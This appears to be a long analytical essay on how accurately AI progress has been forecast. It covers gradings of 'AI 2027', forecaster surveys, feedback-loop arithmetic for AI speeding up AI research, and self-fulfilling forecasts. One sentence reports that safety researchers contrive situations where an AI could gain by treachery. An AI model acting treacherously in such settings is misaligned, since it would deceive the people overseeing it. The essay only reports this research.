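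Other technical predictions failed. Kokotajlo expected AI to master the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and companies to produce agents by training language models on similar games. The program Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, although Kokotajlo recalls that it matched people only when they didn't know it was an AI. Companies later trained their agents on mathematics, coding and web research instead of such games.

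His business predictions were mixed. He correctly expected AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to recover their training costs, and AI assistants to take off in 2026. But he thought new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, and it got worse. He also expected the hype to fade that year and chatbots to gain users more slowly than they did. He now thinks he slightly underestimated how far AI would spread.

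Kokotajlo's main social prediction was that AI would produce a surge of propaganda and censorship, and that political and religious groups, including a Mormon coalition, would end up with separate versions of the internet. The split didn't happen. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and to moderate political speech accordingly, and he assumed they would keep doing so with better tools. Instead they moderated less, and some began to support Donald Trump. Kokotajlo had extrapolated a social trend much as he had extrapolated technical ones, but the people responsible for it changed course.

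It is harder to say whether he was wrong about propaganda. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but he also said the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone realising. The people who run networks of fake accounts know more about the effect, but they don't publish their results.

Some of his political and social predictions came true. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China, though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he predicted this for mid-2024 and it happened in late 2022. He also foresaw that companies would train chatbots in how to talk about their feelings. He correctly predicted that safety researchers would contrive situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and that people would argue about what the results meant.

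The graders don't always agree. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. The independent reviewer listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive successes. Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo accepted her verdict.

### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo first graded *AI 2027* themselves, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They estimated that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. At a steady 50%, events that took one year in the scenario would take two in reality.

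Individual predictions varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario predicted that companies would reach that value in June.

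Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions held up. By late 2025, coding agents were making substantial changes to programs on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels for biological weapons, in line with the scenario's warning that AI could help terrorists design them. But the scenario put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the AI Futures Project estimated the actual lead at zero to two months.

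The 65% figure also depends on how the graders calculated it. They averaged the results within each category and then across categories. Treating all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, partly because 7 of them were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Progress on METR's 80% task horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the group's model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as its published graph showed, which contained an error.

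In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It had also dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the increase may partly reflect an easier set of predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by another reader, had put progress only about one month behind the scenario after its first six months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, progress would have been about two months behind.

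*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), an independent tracker of 53 *AI 2027* predictions, appears to contradict Nardo. It rates 27 of them as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or couldn't be tested yet. Most capability predictions were late, while those about safety, security and government were on time or early. The main example of an early one is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year earlier than a comparable system in the scenario. Finding flaws is itself a capability, though, so this example is evidence that technical forecasts are too cautious rather than that social forecasts are accurate.

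### Nardo's comparison by domain

The table sorts the main claims that these graders discussed from *What 2026 Looks Like* and *AI 2027*.

| Domain | Right | Right event, wrong date | Wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Chatbots, then "notes to self", then agents; size of the largest training run in 2024; coding agents in 2025; AI that could help with biological weapons | AI playing Diplomacy well | Agents trained on games; 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | No substantially bigger models in 2024; pace of METR's task horizon |
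| Business | Revenue covering training costs in 2023; AI assistants in 2026; OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | A $500 billion valuation | Chip shortage easing in 2024; hype fading in 2024; a clear lead for one American company | None |
| Politics and society | Companies shaping how chatbots discuss feelings; disputes over contrived safety tests | American limits on chip exports to China | Separate ideological internets; China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026 | AI propaganda; political persuasion by AI; growth in public attention to AI |

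Forecasts about technology were right a little more often than those about business or about politics and society. Of the claims with a clear verdict, four of seven about technology were right, compared with three of seven about business and two of five about politics and society. A single different verdict would change these shares noticeably.

Nardo finds a sharper contrast between technical and social forecasts partly because of how the forecasts are sorted. Three of the five successes on the "mostly technical" list concern revenue, the arrival of assistants and what companies let chatbots say about themselves. The list of failures omits the forecasts about Diplomacy and game training, and neither list includes the chip export controls. Nardo also quotes Kokotajlo's admission that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion, but leaves out that Kokotajlo called the matter uncertain.

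Counting claims equally may be unfair to Nardo, however, because some were more central than others. Kokotajlo's technical story centered on the path from chatbots to agents, which came true, but the divided internet at the core of his social story didn't happen. A planner who relied on the essay in 2021 would have prepared well for the technology and badly for the politics.

Both scenarios also had the same lead author, and other people have made much worse technical forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several that were too bold. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Other forecasts were too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a list of things its author expected AI not to manage by the end of the year,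 including playing a game like Pokémon at the level of a typical ten-year-old. By June, one model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

Technical forecasts can also fail because of a single wrong number. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a well-known model of when transformative AI would arrive. Scott Alexander's later review, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calls it impressive that she came close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing power. But she had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243, a 65-fold difference. She had long, direct records of spending and computing prices but not of algorithmic progress, which she estimated mainly from a study of an easy image-recognition task where most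 of the simple improvements had already been made.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

In the gradings so far, people chose which claims to check after the fact. Surveys with fixed questions avoid this. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, reviews one such survey, released by the AI Digest. In it, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

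Comparing these forecasts with the simplest possible rule, that nothing will change, gives a measure of skill:

skill = 1 − |forecast − outcome| / |starting value − outcome|.

A forecast scores 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it is as accurate as assuming no change, and below 0 if it is less accurate than that.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
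| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | −4.6 |

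The forecasters beat the rule on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but did far worse than it on public concern. This is the best support for Nardo's claim so far, because the same forecasters answered all the questions with the same lead time. But only one question was about public opinion, and the forecast for it was off by just 1.4 percentage points. That would have been accurate enough for a politician who only wanted to know whether AI would dominate the next year's politics.

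A forecast of no change is also too easy to beat on benchmarks, because the best score so far can never fall. *Predictability of Complex Systems* describes a similar problem with forecasts of scientists' h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite their work. Those forecasts looked impressive mainly because the index accumulates over a career. A tougher baseline for AI would extend the previous year's trend. Many respondents seem to have done this for revenue, assuming it would double or triple. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold from a better estimate of $6.4 billion for the end of 2024.

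Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its own models. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. These outcomes depended on both what the models could do and what the company chose to declare. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework. Social questions are especially vulnerable to this because the institutions involved can change the definitions before the answer is due.

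METR's task horizon also grew faster in 2026 than experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. A technical forecast can therefore get the direction of progress right and still badly misjudge its speed.

The longest series of fixed forecasts comes from the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the report grades them itself a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, which is a score of 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

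An analysis of the predictions up to 2024 scores them by topic. Research predictions scored 63% and hardware predictions 44%, for a combined 56% across 24 technical predictions. Policy predictions scored 67% and geopolitical predictions 38%, for a combined 55% across 10 social predictions. On these figures, technical forecasts did almost no better than social ones. The 63% for research may be a fairer technical score, because some of the hardware predictions were really about company mergers and share prices. But with only 10 social predictions, one more success in place of a miss would have raised the social score from 55% to 65%.

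Many of the authors' misses were early rather than completely wrong. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. With a five-year deadline, it would have counted as a success, so nobody can fairly compare a technical forecast for next year with a political one for the next decade.

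### What would settle the question

The evidence mildly favours Nardo, mostly because one widely read author was better on technology than on politics and one group of forecasters misjudged public concern. Selection makes the author's record look more informative than it is. If hundreds of people write stories about the future, some will do well partly by luck, and readers will later pay most attention to those. Cantrell and colleagues faced the same problem with their thousands of models. They chose the best model using one part of the data and tested it on another, because its score on the first part would have overstated its accuracy. Forecasters can be tested the same way, by choosing them on their past record and grading only what they predict next.

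Self-grading adds another bias, even when the graders are honest, because someone has to decide what a vague claim meant. *What 2026 Looks Like* includes the claim that "the hype is building", which almost any year since 2021 could satisfy. Technical claims often need less interpretation because they come with a benchmark and a number. Grading vague social claims too generously or too strictly will make social forecasters look better or worse than they are.

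A fair comparison of technical and social forecasting would pair questions of each kind before anyone knew the answers. For example, forecasters could predict the best score on a particular benchmark in December 2029 and the share of Americans who will name AI as the country's biggest problem at that time. They could also predict whether a model will pass a certain cybersecurity test by that date and whether Congress will require outside audits of AI companies. The same people would answer both questions in each pair, and independent judges would decide the outcomes using rules written in advance. The organisers would compare every forecast with two simple predictions, one that assumes no change and one that extends the recent trend.

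Testing whether technical and social forecasts differ in accuracy would take far more questions than anyone has graded so far. If forecasters were right on 70% of technical questions and 50% of social ones, a test would need about 90 independent questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Ten questions about the same law wouldn't count as ten independent questions, because one vote in Congress could decide them all.

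The test would also have to use several lead times. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as people who expected this later. Their forecasts for 2025 therefore gave little reason to trust either group more about the 2030s. Questions with a ten-year lead time could help, but forecasts made now could not be scored until 2036.

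## Whether feedback amplifies or dampens change

People can study how errors in ten-year forecasts would grow before those forecasts come due. If a surprise in AI leads to more surprises in the same direction, a forecaster who missed it will be further off every year. But if people and markets counteract it, much of the error may disappear. The outcome depends on the gain of the feedback loops, which is the share of a change that one trip round a loop adds back.

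### From gain to total effect

Suppose a new coding tool unexpectedly gives an AI company one extra month of progress. The better AI that results speeds up the company's research and adds another *f* months, where *f* is the gain. Those *f* months add *f*² more, and so on, so the total effect is

T = 1 + f + f² + f³ + ...

Everything after the first month is *f* times the whole series. That means T = 1 + fT, which gives

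T = 1/(1 − f).

| Gain | Total effect | Total effect if the gain is 0.05 lower or higher |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 to 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.7 to 20 |

Misjudging the gain by 0.05 changes the total by about 10% when the gain is 0.5, but can double it when the gain is 0.9. Underestimating the gain also throws the total off by more than overestimating it by the same amount. A gain of 0.7 gives a total of 3.3, but if the true gain could be 0.13 higher or lower, the total could be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.9, or from 1.0 below the central estimate to 2.6 above it. The climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker used this arithmetic in 2007 to explain why it is hard to rule out very strong warming. An AI forecaster who is equally unsure in both directions about the gain should likewise allow for a long tail of very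 large effects.

When several loops act on the same quantity, their gains add up. A loop with a gain of 0.5 doubles a change, and one with a gain of 0.4 multiplies it by about 1.7, but together they multiply it by 10. Adding a damping loop with a gain of −0.4 reduces the multiplier to 2. Someone who studies the loops one at a time could therefore badly misjudge their combined effect.

If the gain is 1 or more, the series has no finite total, but growth still takes time because each trip round the loop does. With a gain of 1.2, the tenth trip adds about six times as much as the original change. Ten trips take five years if each lasts six months, and ten months if each lasts one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI that improves AI, calls the length of a trip the generation time. It shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if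 the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the first trip took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips would fit into a year. Real systems would reach a limit first, and the paper predicts that the most explosive growth will end when the generation time can't fall any further.

Damping feedback can also cause instability. Suppose AI investment is $10 billion above its usual level one year, and a legislature responds with rules that push it $12 billion below that level the next. The legislature then relaxes the rules so much that investment rises to $14.4 billion above the usual level, and its next correction pushes investment $17.3 billion below. The gain is −1.2, and the swings keep growing because each correction arrives late and is too big. The formula would give a total of 0.45, but it only works for gains between −1 and 1. If the legislature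 made corrections half as large, the gain would be −0.6 and the swings would die out.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

The amplifying loop that forecasters discuss most is AI doing AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break it into three links. More research leads to better algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable for the same amount of computing power, and more capable models do more research. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of the whole loop is the product:

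gain = (return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability).

Above 1, AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

They have rough data for two of the links. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the return to research at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Multiplying computing power by about 2.7 has typically raised a model's score by 6.5 points, and they assume that an equally large improvement in algorithms does the same. The loop can then sustain itself only if each extra ECI point makes research at least about 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

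Almost nobody has measured that last link. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from two observations. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Engineers at the company later said AI made them four times as productive, at a time when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold increase spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a gain of about 0.6 and a total effect of 2.5.

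The true figure may well be much lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold increase is very likely an overestimate, and they note that people's work is only one part of research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If researchers' work also accounts for a third of the research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total effort by only about 60%. That is 3% per ECI point, which lowers the gain to about 0.2.

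This would nearly settle the disagreement with Naam, whose estimate is much lower. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present gain between 0.1 and 0.2 if the threshold is 1. In the OpenAI data he relies on, models succeeded without help only 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In Anthropic's own data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

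But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to have added more to research than earlier ones, just as GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did. They cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the research decisions of Anthropic's models were better than people's half the time in 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. The amount of code each engineer added per day also rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more research.

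In October, Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain to METR, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. If the newer model scores less than about five ECI points above Mythos 5, that doubling is a gain of more than 15% per point. If researchers' work is only a third of the effort, the models would have to be less than two points apart to exceed that rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR distrusts these polls because staff answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast.

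METR instead estimated how much of the recent speed-up AI had caused, and guessed about 80%. Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so the increase makes up about half of the current pace, and AI would account for about 40% of current progress, or somewhat more if it was already helping before the speed-up. Across METR's full range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, AI's share would be 18% to 53%. This share measures AI's current contribution, so it is not quite the same as the gain, which depends on how much a further improvement would add.

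METR's estimate is also hard to check. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the speed-up varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. He adds that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

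Even a figure that is correct today might not stay correct. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process barely reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making software run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Progress could therefore accelerate in mathematics and coding but not in messier work.

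Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which lowers the gain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where within a few years AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a famous open problem. He expects persistence and a large supply of easy improvements to have a similar effect on AI research. If he is right, the gain could rise suddenly, and a forecast based on its average over the past two years would be far too low.

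### Revenue that pays for computing power

Better AI also brings in money, which pays for more computing power, which makes better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model and add its gain to that of the research loop. If the research loop had a gain of 0.6 and the revenue loop 0.3, together they would multiply a change by 10, compared with 2.5 for the research loop alone.

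Nobody has measured the revenue loop's gain. That would require knowing how much extra money a given improvement in AI brings in and how much extra capability that money buys. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but this doesn't show how much of the growth came from better models rather than from more customers discovering existing ones. AI companies also fund most of their spending with outside investment, so the loop depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn, and it could strengthen or weaken before revenue changes.

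The revenue loop is probably slower than the research loop, since a company can give its researchers a new model in a day but needs much longer to build a data centre. An error in estimating the revenue loop's gain might therefore barely affect a one-year forecast but cause most of the error in a ten-year one.

Limited supply weakens this loop. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing power may be rising because AI is improving faster than companies can add chips. If a company's revenue doubles while the price of computing power rises by half, it can buy only a third more. But high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, so a shortage that slows AI progress for two years may be followed by several years of cheap computing power.

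The supply of computing power also limits the research loop. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and the rest on final training runs. An AI that suggested ten times as many ideas wouldn't speed up research tenfold if there were no more computers to test them on. We don't know how far additional AI labour can replace additional experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite only one study that tried to measure something similar, and that study, which looked at human researchers, was inconclusive.

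Training data may run short as well. AI can write mathematics problems, keep those with answers it can check, and train on them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this is much harder for tasks whose answers are hard to check, and that AI may need new methods that learn from fewer examples. Others think AI will help produce the missing data. This effect is also unmeasured, partly because AI companies publish little about what they spend on data.

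### Slow adoption and public opposition

Slow adoption, which people often list as a damping force, mainly makes the revenue loop weaker and slower. A thermostat provides damping feedback because it turns the heating down further as the room gets warmer, but a company that takes three years to adopt a new tool may take three years whether the tool is good or excellent. Slow adoption would be damping feedback only if better AI made companies more reluctant to use it, for instance because they feared losing control of it.

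AI adoption has so far had little measurable effect on most businesses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. The survey doesn't provide an estimate of the feedback gain, because it doesn't measure how those effects change as AI improves. It also covers years when the available systems were much weaker.

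The same survey shows how a loop can be strong in one industry and weak in the rest of the economy. AI companies' revenue can triple each year even if most of their customers are still experimenting, because customers pay whether or not the experiments succeed. The loop from AI to economic growth and back to investment depends on those experiments succeeding. A forecaster who extrapolates from AI companies' revenue could therefore misjudge productivity even after correctly predicting next year's models.

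Public opposition is a better example of damping, because it can grow as AI companies build more. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. But these figures, which Cunningham and colleagues take from The Economist, don't measure how much computing power the opposition prevented. Some developers may have built elsewhere, and others may have proposed more projects than they needed because they expected some to be cancelled.

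To estimate the gain, researchers would have to measure how much more capacity communities block when companies plan, say, 10% more. If communities block an extra 3%, the gain is −0.3. The response may also be uneven. Residents might ignore the first few data centres in a region and then stop nearly all of them after electricity bills rise, so a gain measured before bills rise would be too close to zero.

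Regulation's effect is even harder to measure, because governments act rarely and for several reasons at once. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents closely, but a law may take years and then apply to AI systems that companies no longer sell. Government policy can also speed up AI development. A company that expects a limit on large training runs next year has a reason to start one now, and a government that fears a foreign rival may respond to rapid progress with subsidies. Whether policy amplifies or dampens change can therefore vary by country and year, and the evidence from 2026 is too thin for even a rough estimate of the effect.

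### Forecasts that change what they predict

Moore's law shows how a forecast can become part of a feedback loop. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's remark that such a pattern, once established, becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". He explained that everyone in the industry knew a company would fall behind if it dropped below the curve. Each firm therefore spent what it needed to keep up, which helped make the forecast come true. Chip makers, investors and governments could also plan around the same dates.

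A shared target like this may have made progress steadier as well as faster. A firm behind the target had to work harder, while a firm far ahead of it might have found that its suppliers and customers weren't ready. If so, progress in transistors was unusually predictable partly because the industry had agreed on a forecast, and technologies without such an agreement may be less predictable. AI companies watch one another's benchmark scores closely, but they have no common timetable for AGI.

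Sarma and colleagues expect AGI forecasts to affect AI's development. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones may slow it by reducing investment. A forecast of rapid progress could also lead governments to regulate AI. If forecasters and people at AI companies belong to the same social circles, they may make the same mistakes and act on them together.

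It might seem that nobody could publish a correct forecast if people react to it. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that this is wrong, provided the forecaster knows how people will react. Suppose companies would build 60 large data centres next year if they saw no forecast, but will build four more for every ten that a public forecast predicts, because they don't want to fall behind. If the forecast is *F*, the number they build is

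y = 60 + 0.4F.

A forecaster who publishes 60 will be wrong, because companies will build 84. If she publishes 100, her forecast will be correct but self-fulfilling, because it will lead companies to build 40 more than the 60 they would have built without it.

The method also works when people react against a forecast. Suppose companies would build 150 data centres if nobody published anything, but local opponents stop five for every ten in the forecast. A forecast of 150 is self-defeating because it leaves only 75. A forecast of 100 is correct again, since 150 − 50 = 100. In general, if the outcome is *a* + *bF*, the correct public forecast is

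F = a/(1 − b).

This is the gain formula again, with *b* as the gain of a loop that runs through the forecast. If *b* is close to 1, a forecaster who slightly misjudges how strongly people will react can end up far from the correct number.

Grunberg and Modigliani's result requires reactions to change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose a government will ban a new model if forecasters predict its release, and will otherwise do nothing. If forecasters predict a release, the ban prevents it, and if they predict no release, the company releases the model, so neither forecast can be correct. Forecasters can solve this problem by publishing a probability if the government also reacts by degrees. For example, if the chance of a ban equals the published chance of a release, a forecast of 50% is correct, because a 50% chance of a ban leaves a 50% chance of a release.

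In practice forecasters don't know how people will react, so they correct their forecasts as results come in. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when a model repeatedly learns from data that its own earlier predictions have changed. In the example with local opponents, a forecaster who always publishes the previous year's result starts with 150, then publishes 75, 112.5, 93.75 and 103.1. The forecasts approach 100, and the error halves every year because *b* is −0.5.

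If opponents react more strongly, so that the outcome is 220 − 1.2*F*, the correct forecast is still 100. But a forecaster who starts with 110, and then uses each year's outcome as her next forecast, will see 88 data centres, then 114.4, then 82.7. Her forecasts get worse every year even though she revises them after each mistake.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which the forecasts settle:

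ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how strongly the data shift when the prediction changes. The other two numbers describe the penalty for errors, which the model is fitted to minimise. γ is how sharply the penalty curves around its lowest point, and β is how fast its slope can change. For a forecaster who predicts an average and minimises squared errors, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that *b* must lie between −1 and 1. Repeated forecasting therefore works when people react moderately but can fail when they overreact.

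This matters for plans to publish forecasts widely. In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a worldwide system that would combine predictions from people and AI, show them to the public, and update itself from what happens next. They recognise that its predictions would influence the events it learns from, and want it to keep several scenarios instead of one official forecast. That might help, because people who read different forecasts are less likely to all react in the same direction.

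Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, so that two years of improvement take one. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company had planned to make its AI harder to steal and its development easier to monitor by the time it reached this point.

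Those precautions could slow Anthropic's research somewhat. But the company made the announcement in a prospectus for investors, who may respond by providing more money for computing power. Rival companies may also speed up when they read it. The same forecast can therefore dampen and amplify change at the same time, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Measuring whether the gain is rising

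The most useful number for the research loop is how much each ECI point adds to research, measured separately for successive models. If that return rose from 9% towards 15% per point, the loop would be approaching the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model, although the threshold would move if the other two links changed. Faster progress alone wouldn't show that the gain is rising, because companies could also speed up progress by buying more computing power.

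An AI company could measure how much a newer model helps its research by randomly assigning some research teams the newest model and others an older one, with the same computing power for every team. After several months, it would compare the improvements the teams had made rather than how productive they felt. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simpler way to estimate how much computing power limits research, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling only the researchers would hardly help, AI that replaces researchers won't help much either.

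Companies could also publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but the share may still be small if it started out tiny. The company has since published how well its models predict text after their initial training and proposed this as a way to track the pace of AI, as Zvi notes in *AI #196*. These scores would be a better measure of progress in algorithms if companies also disclosed how much computing power they used to train each model, since larger training runs improve the scores too.

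For the revenue loop, researchers could track how much new funding AI companies receive after a model does better than expected, and how much computing power the money buys. For public opposition, they could compare how much planned data centre capacity communities block in regions with faster and slower building, and record how long each response takes. The delay matters because a strong response that can steady the system when it comes quickly can cause swings when it comes late. Surveys that link each company's use of AI to its output would show whether adoption is strengthening as models improve.

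To combine these results, researchers would have to express them in the same unit, such as the months of AI progress gained or lost within a year of a one-month surprise. They would also need precise measurements, because an estimate of 0.8 for the net gain, give or take 0.15, would be consistent with a total effect anywhere from 2.9 to 20 times the initial surprise.

The most important data belong to companies that have reasons to keep them private. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defends them partly because a full account of what is driving the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, publishing a detailed measurement of the speed-up could increase it. Companies could reduce this risk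 by letting outside evaluators see the details, apply the same method to every company, and publish only the size of the speed-up and its margin of error.

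## Whether a break in the trend can be recognised in time

If advances in AI start to speed up AI research more than they do now, progress will depart from its past trend. But a few months of fast progress look much the same whether the underlying process has changed or the latest models happened to do well. With more data, forecasters will eventually be able to tell which explanation is right, though governments and companies may have to act before then.

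### How much of the past to use

In the 1990s the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry concluded that the main cause of bad failures in economic forecasting is a shift in level, meaning a change in the average around which a series moves. Suppose unemployment averages 5%, and a model assumes that any gap from the average halves each year. If the average rises to 9%, unemployment settles there, but each year the model predicts a fall to 7% the next year, until someone re-estimates it. A change in how fast the gaps close does less harm, because unemployment is above its average in some years and below it in others, so the errors roughly cancel.

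A forecast for a technology that improves exponentially depends on the average growth rate. A forecaster who assumes that a quantity doubles every seven months, when it has begun to double every four, will underestimate it by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 14 after three.

Discarding old data protects against this, but leaves fewer years over which to average out the noise. Take Farmer and Lafond's random walk, with yearly shocks of size *K*, and suppose the growth rate rose by *d* exactly *b* years ago. A forecaster who averages the last *m* years, where *m* is at least *b*, will typically misjudge the new growth rate by

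√(K²/m + d²(1 − b/m)²).

As the record gets longer, the first term (noise) shrinks and the second (bias toward the old trend) grows. With *K* = 0.4 and a break two years ago, the typical errors in the yearly growth rate (in natural logarithms) are as follows.

| Data used | No break | Growth rose by 0.3 | Growth rose by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 years | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last 4 years | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
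| Last 8 years | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

Eight years of data work best if growth has not changed and worst if it has risen a lot. After the smaller rise, four years work better than two, even though half of the four-year data come from before the rise. The forecaster has to choose how many years to use without knowing whether growth has risen or by how much.

She can find out by waiting, but it can take years. Even if she knows the old growth rate exactly, the new one differs from it by two standard errors only after about (2K/d)² years, which is 1.8 years for the larger rise and 7.1 for the smaller. Measuring more often helps only against measurement errors. If the shocks are real, measuring every month wouldn't shorten the wait, because average growth depends only on the first and last values.

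### One table, three futures

In January 2026, METR (2026) published three doubling times for its 50% task horizon, based on records that start in different years. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending each trend two years from that point gives very different horizons.

| Record starts in | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
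|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | about 70 hours | under 2 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | about 255 hours | 6 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | about 1,610 hours | 40 |

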